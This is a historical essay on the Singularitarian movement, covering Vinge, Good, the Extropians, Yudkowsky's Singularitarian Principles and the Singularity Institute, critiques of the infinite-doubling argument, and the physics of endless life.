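# The Singularitarian movement and how outsiders received it

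## Who the Singularitarians were

The Singularitarians were a small community of technology enthusiasts who wanted to create an intelligence greater than any human's. They expected that event, the Singularity, to change human life more than anything before it. The community grew out of an older circle of Californian futurists called the Extropians and took shape on internet mailing lists around 2000. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who published its principles at twenty and helped found an institute to carry them out. By 2013 the institute had dropped "Singularity" from its name, and people were using "Singularitarian" for almost anyone who expected a Singularity.

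### The ideas they started from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word "Singularity" its present meaning. In a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge was thinking of the problem this posed for writers, who now needed a nuclear war in the backstory of any realistic story set more than a century ahead, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

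Ten years later Vinge developed the idea at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
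- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Any one of these would be enough, because something smarter than people would invent things faster, including something smarter still. Vinge compared this to the evolution of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected another jump of that kind, and called the Singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded".

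The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would just be a glut of technical riches. People who used the word later divided over whether it meant very fast progress or minds above the human level.

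The British statistician I. J. Good had described the runaway step in 1965, before Vinge's paper, and called it an "intelligence explosion". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted that it would be docile, and thought it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

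The movement had a simpler version of Good's argument for newcomers. Gordon Worley, who edited the *Singularitarian FAQ*, asked readers to imagine an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first design takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that three, and the whole endless series takes two years, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Worley could therefore describe the Singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast. The sum is right, but the argument assumes that each doubling is no harder to design than the last and that nothing physical, such as the time it takes to manufacture a chip, sets a minimum time for each step. Good's argument is sturdier because it doesn't depend on any fixed rate of doubling.

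Two more terms came from the wider culture around the movement. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and human-level intelligence. Uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. According to the Extropy Institute's *Lexicon of Terms* (2003), the appeal was that an uploaded person could upgrade their intelligence, modify themselves and keep a backup in case of accident. The crudest proposal was to scan the brain's neural patterns and simulate them without refining them. Many transhumanists also signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

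### The Extropians

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. McClellan (1995) wrote in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, that More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. More then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he and another graduate student, Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Morrow coined the title as an opposite to "entropy". In *The current definition of "extropy"*, More warned readers not to treat extropy as a scientific measure and described it as a metaphor for what the group valued, such as intelligence, vitality and growth.

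Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, traced the group's faith in free markets and "spontaneous order" to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, was writing as a critic, but his description seems fair, since More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, advertised articles on how to abolish income tax and live free of state control. An e-mail list followed the magazine in 1991. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 according to Hughes, but in 1990 according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference, in 1994, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave it at the second.

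The membership was tiny. When McClellan visited in early 1995, the institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list. More admitted that it was just scraping by. Two years later Troyan (1997), in *Re: Extropian cult listing*, passed on an entry from the reference site alt.culture, whose editors counted fewer than 500 members and called the group a "mini-cult". But the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed* by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew the scene well. Hughes adds a poll of the mailing list from early 2002, in which more than 80% of respondents were male, more than half were under thirty, and 56% called themselves libertarians or some kind of anarchist. The poll presumably reached only those who felt like answering, but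 its results match everyone else's description.

### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, one of the Extropians McClellan named, invented many words, including "Singularitarian" in 1991. The Extropy Institute's lexicon gives its original meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Little happened to the word for most of the 1990s.

Yudkowsky wrote his first essay on the Singularity in 1996, at seventeen, and started a Singularitarian mailing list in March 1999. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum wiki, he recalled that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), published on 1 January 2000, redefined both halves of the term. "-arian" would now mean an advocate rather than a believer, and "Singularity" would mean the event itself rather than the idea of it. A Singularitarian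 was therefore someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end".

This narrowed the term. Worley's FAQ explained that a person could be certain the Singularity was coming and still not be a Singularitarian. But Yudkowsky conceded that many Singularitarians weren't as active as they would like, and that their activism might for the moment consist of waiting for something to do. He also named transhumanism and Extropianism as the movement's intellectual heritage.

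No organisation decided who was a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky called it a personal decision and disclaimed any authority over the others, so there is no membership figure to compare with the Extropians' 360. Not everyone took the disclaimer seriously. In September 2000, after a member asked for a formal vote on whether to say "Singularitarians" or "Singularians", John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians". Because "This is not a cult," Yudkowsky replied in a post titled *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, Grigg should wash out his mouth with soap.

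The community's main meeting place was another mailing list, SL4, which opened in February 2000 for discussion of superintelligent AI, transhumanism and risks to human survival. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", a level on Yudkowsky's scale of future shock, which ranks people by how strange a technology they can contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list that someone at level two can think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair".

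Yudkowsky's future shock scale was partly a joke, but people also used it for recruiting. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, told readers they could recognise their own level because lower ones would seem boring and higher ones flaky. It also gave advice on moving people up the scale by choosing words carefully. Although the group prided itself on taking the strangest ideas in its stride, Yudkowsky complained that almost everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant what no longer shocked them.

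### The Singularity Institute

On the day he published the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also circulated *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The *Plan* proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky wanted this done quickly because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to lead to a war that could kill everyone. The work would need a nonprofit to employ full-time staff, rent supercomputers and receive tax-deductible donations.

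Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute launched a new programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. It attracted money and attention after moving from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations that winter and joined the board of advisers.

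The institute's purpose also changed. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. Over the next three years he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The statements of purpose in the institute's tax filings changed in the same direction. The first was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that stays benevolent towards people. From 2007 the staff wrote of AI that would be "safe, stable and self-modifying". In 2013 the aim became to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, whoever creates it. Tax filings are weak evidence of an organisation's daily work, but the institute's work changed too. From 2013 it put less effort into outreach and more into mathematical research on Friendly AI.

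### Kurzweil, the Summits and the loss of the word

Most of the public learned about the Singularity from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Kurzweil defines a Singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", which drops the earlier duty to act. *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on the community's own website, LessWrong, records that others stretched the word further, to anyone who predicts a Singularity. It also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps not a serious one, that the original activists call themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

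The disagreement was about the Singularity itself as well as the label. Kurzweil's version rested on accelerating change, the exponential improvement of technology and especially of computing power. Vinge's version, often called the event horizon, was about the limits of prediction. Yudkowsky still described Vinge's version as central in 2000, but he later came to favour Good's intelligence explosion, which requires only a machine able to improve itself and does not depend on a smooth curve of progress.

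The institute and Kurzweil nevertheless launched the Singularity Summit together at Stanford University in May 2006. It ran every year until October 2012, moving between the Bay Area and New York. Speaking there is poor evidence that someone belonged to the movement, because the speakers included non-believers such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben in 2006, the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007 and the psychologist Steven Pinker in 2012. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that the Summit was its main publicity tool but had always been off-topic for the institute, because people came to talk about whatever technology interested them.

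By then there was also a Singularity University, which taught entrepreneurs and others about new technology and had Kurzweil as its driving force. Fox thought it had almost nothing in common with the institute except the word "Singularity". Kurzweil was on the institute's board for some years, but a commenter who had read the minutes told Fox that Kurzweil hadn't known this for most of that time.

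The university bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to give up its own name. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave brand confusion as the reason. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly on his personal website that the term "Singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and advised readers to forget the word. On the same page he declared everything he had produced up to 2002 completely obsolete. That includes the *Principles* and the *Plan*, the fullest statements the movement left, so critics who quote them are quoting positions their author has disowned.

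### Three groups under one name

Outsiders tended to run all these people together, and they had some excuse. Worley's FAQ sent newcomers to the Extropians' list as well as to SL4. More spoke at the first Summit, and Goertzel counted Kurzweil among the well-known names behind Extropianism. Even Hughes, who knew the scene from inside, wrote in 2002 of "the extropians' Singularity" and called Kurzweil a singularitarian. The groups still wanted different things:

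- The Extropians wanted to overcome limits of every kind, starting with their own bodies and habits, and most of them wanted the state out of the way. The Singularity was one interest among many. More even had a separate word, "Surge", for a slower transition that would take months or years.
- The activists around the institute had a single goal. Worley wrote that they worked only on technologies that lead to the Singularity and left other advances to wait until afterwards. They kept the Extropians' hostility to regulation but not their range of interests.
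- Kurzweil's followers expected the general acceleration of technology to bring the Singularity about. They might invest, study or look after their health in the meantime, but nothing in Kurzweil's definition required them to build anything.

Some criticisms apply to one group of Singularitarians but not to another. Hughes, for example, argued that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. This is a fair criticism of people who were waiting for technology to advance, but a weak one of those who defined membership by action. People who belonged to none of the groups were also mistaken for Singularitarians. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, complained that others took him for one as soon as he called himself a transhumanist or spoke warmly of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

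The people and their ideas went in several directions. More, who had joined the cryonics organisation Alcor as a student, was its head when he and Vita-More edited a collection of transhumanist writing. The World Transhumanist Association, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had organised in the late 1990s as a broader and less libertarian alternative to the Extropians, renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. Yudkowsky started the website LessWrong in 2009 to teach clearer thinking, and it brought the institute many of its later recruits. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, became important backers of the institute. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the grants from one of them, Open Philanthropy, at over $14.7 million by July 2022. The standard university textbook on AI included the idea of Friendly AI in its 2009 edition,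 and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the Summit in 2010. Few people still call themselves Singularitarians, though Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* mentions that its writer still has "singularitarian" printed on his business card.

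## What the movement promised about power and the far future

The long edition of the *Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky revised in April 2001, is the fullest statement of what Singularitarians hoped for. Yudkowsky first tried to write each of its nine principles as an absolute test, strict enough to apply even to an AI that wanted to join, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions of a Singularitarian. The other five describe what he thought most members believed, and a member could reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian.

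### The principles that defined a member

- The principle of Singularity left members free to disagree about what greater-than-human intelligence would lead to. Yudkowsky thought the disagreement should hardly affect their work. Someone who expected very fast economic growth to end hunger ought to divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected the whole planet to become a computer.
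- Under Activism, a member had to act. Yudkowsky even put rough numbers on this: helping when a chance came up was 25%, looking for chances was 50%, and planning and creating them was 80%.
- Under Ultratechnology, the Singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with machines, "something really cool that happens when we press a button". Members could have religious reasons for wanting it, as long as they kept those reasons out of the engineering and mostly to themselves.
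- Under Globalism, a member had to want the Singularity for everyone and to share whatever fate it brought. "You can be in it for the godhood," Yudkowsky wrote, but only if you believe that godhood is available to everyone else too. Someone who hoped to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind was a "posthumanist" and didn't qualify.

Globalism is the most demanding of the four. Yudkowsky wanted it in the definition because he feared that people with a private or elitist version of the dream would take over the word, and that outsiders would then be right to call the members Nazis. But he allowed that the first group to build an AI might end up in control of everything, in which case a member only had to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian get there first. Members were expected to share humanity's fate, but the definition didn't require them to ask the rest of humanity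 what it wanted.

### What most members were supposed to believe

Yudkowsky called the best outcome Apotheosis, which means becoming a god. Every human being could grow without limit in mind, intelligence and strength of personality, and could live "not for a billion years, or ten-to-the-billionth years, but forever". Critics who call the movement a religion later emphasized this passage. Yudkowsky immediately acknowledged that such a future "may be unattainable". In most scenarios where it failed, superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human in practically every field) had no particular reason to be fond of people and broke them up for spare atoms.

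Yudkowsky also had a more ordinary motive. About 150,000 people die every day, and he thought most of the rest led lives of quiet desperation. He wrote that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye because he was working to end all of it permanently, though he added that he could never promise this.

The principle of Solidarity contains the argument for hurrying. Yudkowsky thought that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. He favored superintelligence because a mind, unlike a weapon, can have a conscience. He argued that waiting a generation would not change the choice, and that many people then alive would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive until Apotheosis.

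This argument is serious only if a superintelligence is likely to have a conscience. Yudkowsky also considered the worst case, in which people somehow knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He ranked it well below Apotheosis. The successor would have to actually be better, so a machine that killed everyone and then did nothing worthwhile would not count as a Shiva-Singularity.

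Yudkowsky gave his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian under the principle of Intelligence. A Neanderthal could not have understood a debate about the Singularity, and Socrates could not have predicted the 1800s. Yudkowsky believed he would get everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered. So it made sense to create minds that could find them. I think this is the movement's best argument because it doesn't depend on any list of benefits.

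But it also counts against haste, because people who expect to be wrong about the fundamentals have a reason to delay anything they can't undo.

Under the principle of independence, each member held the Singularity as a personal goal and would carry on alone even if "a tragic trucking accident" killed all the others. Money created no debts between members. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan and Bob hires Carol to program it, Alice isn't a patron and Carol isn't really an employee, because each is using the others to reach the same goal. Yudkowsky warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than anyone else's.

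Under Nonsuppression, members did not try to stop technologies they feared, even though Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause a war. He thought a ban would only move the research to rogue states and terrorists. He also thought that transhumanists who feared nanotechnology and those who feared AI would waste their strength sabotaging each other, and that public fear of one technology would spread to the rest. Finally, he didn't trust himself or anyone else to know which technology to suppress. He accepted controls on the spread of dangerous technologies, as with nuclear weapons, but not on their development. Yudkowsky later abandoned this position entirely and called for a halt to AI development.

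### The argument from speed

The movement's best-known argument for a sudden Singularity comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky put online in early 1996. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), quotes the main passage. The argument starts from the claim that computing speed doubles every two "subjective" years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Once AIs match human researchers, they do the work themselves, running on the computers they are improving, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Worley's FAQ. Here the first doubling takes two years, so computing speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

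An e-mail of November 1996, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, calculated a date for the Singularity using a doubling time of eighteen months, which reduces the total for the infinite series to three years. The brain was thought to need 10^17 operations per second, and computers of the time could perform 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or 25 years. Adding the three years for the series gives a date of roughly 2025.

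In *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians' mailing list whether anyone before him had suggested that the process might actually go to infinity. Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out the speed argument in 1985.

The sum depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If each doubling takes *c* times as much subjective work as the one before, but the researchers have become twice as fast, it takes *c*/2 times as long on the calendar. The total is four years if *c* is 1 and eight years if *c* is 1.5. If *c* is 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If *c* is above 2, progress slows down. So the argument still holds if the work gets somewhat harder with each doubling, as long as *c* stays below 2.

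Manufacturing is a bigger problem. After twenty doublings, computers are about a million times faster, and the twenty-first doubling has to take one minute, including the time to build the new machines and switch them on. After about sixty, a doubling has to take less time than light needs to cross a centimetre. Ken Clements made a similar point on the list within hours of Yudkowsky's question. He said that the main constraint on making a computer will at some stage be the time it takes to move atoms into position, which the speed of light limits.

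Chalmers adds that speed and intelligence are separate. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person may still be no smarter, and in principle either could explode without the other. He accepts that physical limits rule out infinite speed or intelligence, but he thinks both could still go far beyond human levels fairly quickly, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

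### What Yudkowsky conceded

By then Yudkowsky had withdrawn the calculation as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. An open discussion followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson quoted the doubling passage there and challenged it. On 18 September Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it as an illustration of explosive growth and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He said nothing justified assuming that the eighteen-month doublings would continue endlessly or that AIs would have the same abilities as people.

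This was only a partial retreat. Yudkowsky called the sum pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. He now expected several sharp jumps instead of a smooth series. He still believed in positive feedback, meaning that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* magazine, Yudkowsky recalled that he and others had "half-seriously speculated that the function goes to infinity". The sum remained in use after his concession. Worley's FAQ, which directed newcomers to a mailing list that opened in 2000, still explained the Singularity to them with endless doublings.

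In the September post, Yudkowsky replaced the sum with a weaker argument. He wrote that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a staff on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He gave a reason for believing this that nobody else could check: "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

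Yudkowsky (1998) gave a much better argument in *Singularity Analysis*, an essay for the same discussion. It described a self-improving AI in terms of three quantities: its computing power, the efficiency of its code, and the intelligence that results from both. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent again. If each gain leads to a much smaller one, the AI gets stuck, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another that is at least as large, the AI takes off. At some point it can also design better hardware, which increases its computing power.

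Max More had objected that AI might well reach the human level but would not jump straight from there to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He strengthened it by adding that all humans have much the same level of intelligence, so perhaps there is a universal bottleneck at that level. He answered that people can't rewire their own brains, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a machine that can rewrite its own program. He expected AI to get stuck somewhere below the human level, break through, and pass humans quickly, but he said several times that More could be right.

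Later writers have kept this question but dropped the doubling sum. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from 2008, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and doubted that chips would then improve ten times as fast. His example doesn't involve AIs that run on the chips themselves, but it suggests that faster computers alone don't speed up research in proportion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one, which people can try to measure, unlike the infinite series. Once AI does the research, progress speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the quality of the software, and slows down if it less than doubles it.

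### Giving up the certainty of survival

On the second day of Hanson's discussion, Yudkowsky (1998) posted a more personal piece, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He recalled that as a boy he had wanted to live as an upload in his favourite science fiction worlds, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Reading Vinge replaced those dreams with the Singularity. The movement also took from Vinge's fiction the word "Power", meaning a being as far above humans as humans are above animals. Yudkowsky had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had assumed that ethical Powers would let him live and make him one of them. He came to find this new dream suspiciously convenient.

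By September 1998 he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency alone might require it. He said he was willing to accept that his only reward would be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race. He argued that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years, and asked whether it was so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater.

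*Singularity Analysis* reduces the fate of humans to three questions: whether superintelligences need atoms for anything, whether they consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they need atoms and don't value humans, "we're dead". Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, and the arguments changed from month to month. He concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

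Yudkowsky had noticed that his philosophy kept leading to conclusions he wanted, and he corrected for it, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a believer who has talked himself into eternal life. The strange result was that he described his dedication to the Singularity as "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities in question were 0% or 90%. He counted this as a strength because it let him weigh the arguments calmly, but it also meant that bad news about survival could not change the plan. That makes sense only if delay could never improve the odds and whatever replaced humanity would be good enough to justify the loss. He supported the first claim with an argument about the race against nanotechnology. For the second, he relied on his belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and pursue it. When he gave up that belief over the next few years,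 he no longer had a case for going as fast as possible.

### Three sizes of claim

Members also disagreed about how much growth to expect. *Singularity Analysis* lists three views: that self-improvement continues forever, that it reaches infinity after a finite time, or that it dies out at a level "unimaginably far above human intelligence". Much of the confusion about the movement's promises comes from failing to distinguish between a very large future, one with no known limit, and one that is literally infinite.

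A very large future only requires that humans are far below the upper limit of intelligence, and there is good evidence that they are. Yudkowsky put the speed of neurons at about 200 signals per second, while an ordinary processor already ran at around a billion steps per second. Nothing in physics suggests that the human brain is the best possible arrangement of matter. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, reviewed trends in computing and found that processing speed was still far from its physical limits.

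Many members thought that even their fellow enthusiasts were too timid about the far future. In an August 1999 post, Yudkowsky complained about people who believed in nanotechnology as if it were Santa Claus. He said they wanted a luxury Mercedes and stopped thinking once they worked out that nanotechnology could build one, even though the same machines would change society beyond recognition. He also wrote that he despised "childhood fantasies of omnipotence".

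The best-known hopes for the cosmos are also very large. Moravec imagined machine descendants of humanity spreading outward from the Sun and converting lifeless matter into mind. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and expected intelligence eventually to expand through the universe at the speed of light. His 2005 book described the universe waking up as intelligence saturates its matter and energy. All this is vast but finite at any given date, because nothing travels faster than light.

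The Extropians preferred to speak of growth with no fixed limit. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists "Perpetual Progress" as the first of seven principles, replacing the "Boundless Expansion" of earlier versions. Extropians sought an "indefinite lifespan", the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and expansion into the universe, "advancing without end". More expected no shortage of resources for this, because migration into space would immensely enlarge the supply.

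More didn't distinguish between an indefinite lifespan, which has no set end, and the bigger claim of one "without end". Someone who doesn't age may still die in an accident, or when the stars go out. People can also know that a limit exists without knowing when anyone will reach it. Anders Sandberg, himself a transhumanist, worked out some of the constraints on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets. Density, speed, size, heat and communication limit intelligent beings whatever their motives, culture or technology.

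The Apotheosis passage, with its "forever", made an infinite promise. So did a 1990 article in *Extropy* signed "A", which the LessWrong post *arch anarchism and immortality* discusses. "A" wanted people to overcome even the laws of nature, arguing that these are only regularities people have observed so far. In 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky debated what a civilisation could do with "aleph-null flops", meaning infinitely many calculations per second. Yudkowsky thought it would still face hard choices about how to improve itself, and Bostrom replied that it could at least finish improving itself as quickly as it liked.

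Many members wanted less than literal infinity. One who posted as Zero Powers thought a few billion years would satisfy his curiosity. In July 2001 he wrote, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in reply, that "a couple thousand eons or so would sure be nice". When Zero Powers worried about boredom, Yudkowsky answered that the number of enjoyable things to do might grow exponentially with a mind's processing power, an idea he developed as Fun Theory. In April 2001, a list member called Mitch wrote about rebooting the human condition with cosmic computers and described himself as one of "the very few" people on the lists with that interest. A few messages can't show what the majority thought, but they suggest that only a minority wanted literal infinity.

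Whether the promised future is infinite or merely enormous affects how a person ought to choose. If an infinite future has infinite value, any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite loss. The value of an enormous but finite future has to be multiplied by its probability and compared with the alternatives.

### Could life last forever?

Physicists had taken up this question long before the Singularitarians. In *Time Without End*, Freeman Dyson (1979) set out to make the end of the universe a respectable subject, after noticing that the few existing papers on it read like pleas not to be taken seriously. The usual view was that life would burn up if the universe collapsed and freeze if it expanded forever. Dyson agreed that life would not survive a collapse, but thought it could continue forever in an expanding universe.

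Dyson's argument rests on a scaling law for living things. He assumed that a mind rebuilt to run at half its former temperature would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take twice as long and use half as much energy. If a civilisation thinks a million thoughts, halves its temperature, thinks another million, and so on, the total energy used is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times that of the first stage. It could therefore think infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy. However, because very cold things lose heat slowly, it would have to hibernate for longer and longer periods to get rid of its waste heat.

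This is the same series as in "Staring into the Singularity", but Dyson used it to ration energy, and his civilisation has infinite time, so it never needs to do anything infinitely fast. He explicitly assumed that the laws of physics stay the same, that the relevant ones are already known, and that protons never decay. While the paper was in press, he added a note that new theories predicted that protons do decay. He admitted that his answers might only reflect his "optimistic philosophical bias".

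Frank Tipler, by contrast, based his hopes in *The Physics of Immortality* on a universe that collapses. As everything falls together, temperatures rise without limit. Tipler argued that life could steer the collapse so that some directions became hotter than others, and could use the temperature difference as a source of energy. Thought would keep speeding up, so that infinitely many thoughts would fit into the finite time before the end. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, identified it with God, and expected it to bring back the dead as simulations. He declared theology a branch of physics. His scheme requires life to fill the universe and control it on the largest scale, and above all it requires the universe to collapse.

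In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counted against Tipler's theory. Prospect's *The science of eternity* reports that a final collapse is out of favour and that cosmologists expect the universe to expand forever, getting colder and more diffuse.

Acceleration also undermined Dyson's argument. In his model, new galaxies keep coming into view, but in an accelerating universe distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman revisited Dyson's question and reached the opposite answer. A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. Acceleration also fills space with very faint radiation, which prevents anything from cooling below around 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero without using energy. At that temperature the energy needed for each thought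 stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. A civilisation can also gather only a finite amount of information, so even one that never ran down would eventually have nothing new to think.

Their conclusion depends on the acceleration continuing, and nobody yet knows what causes it. But on current physics, the Apotheosis of the *Principles* can't last forever, though it could last an extremely long time. Dyson estimated that the longest-lived stars will take about 10^14 years to burn out and cool, thousands of times the present age of the universe.

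Some members thought they should look beyond current physics. In November 2000 one of them suggested that physicists' reluctance to take time travel and negative energy seriously was a "blind spot", like the old belief that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Another member replied that new technology works within the laws of physics, and that people shouldn't build an argument on points outside current theories unless they can derive a concrete result.

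## The charge that it mistook science fiction for fact

### The press portraits

The first press portraits of the Extropians are full of science fiction. McClellan's cover story for *The Observer*, published on 26 March 1995, opens in Los Angeles with a young man called Jay Prime Positive, who wanted several bodies after uploading, at least one of them female, as well as copies of himself. Jay and other members had met in a Culver City apartment to discuss the institute's lack of money. They talked about a book, courses in future studies and a cable news programme, which reminded McClellan of Soviet reports on tractor production because it would skip disasters and report newly discovered genes and faster chips.

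One of the regulars, Regina Pancake, worked for a company that made props for science fiction films and television shows such as *Star Trek*. Romana Machado, who fixed software bugs at Apple, had named herself after a character in *Doctor Who*. Science fiction paperbacks dominated Max More's apartment. He liked Robert Heinlein but didn't much like William Gibson, whose books he found too gloomy and too full of lowlifes. As a boy, he had sketched rocket boots and filled a book with superpowers he had invented.

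McClellan wrote that it might be hard not to dismiss the Extropians as "fanboys who have confused science fiction for science fact", but he wasn't sure that was right. He said scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas, and he thought the Extropians' extremism made them a "revealing mirror" of American techno-culture. He didn't name the laboratories, but the claim is plausible, since the Extropians' first two keynote speakers, Moravec and Minsky, worked at Carnegie Mellon and MIT.

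A week later, the *Ottawa Citizen* printed a shortened, harsher version as *Up, up and away* (1995). The editors kept the line about fanboys and the remark about laboratories but cut the mirror and More's main defence, that his ideas needed no new physics.

Ed Regis, an American science writer, had written about the Extropians before McClellan did. He attended the 1994 conference and published "Meet the Extropians" in *Wired* the same year. According to Hughes in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the article greatly increased the group's visibility. Regis was more sympathetic to the Extropians than McClellan was. Their FAQ, which survives in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, recommended ten books on the basics of their thought, two of them fiction, and the list included Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. His *Wired* article also makes much of the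 handshake, but he was more interested in the Extropians' old-fashioned enthusiasm for progress and growth than in whether they had confused fiction with fact.

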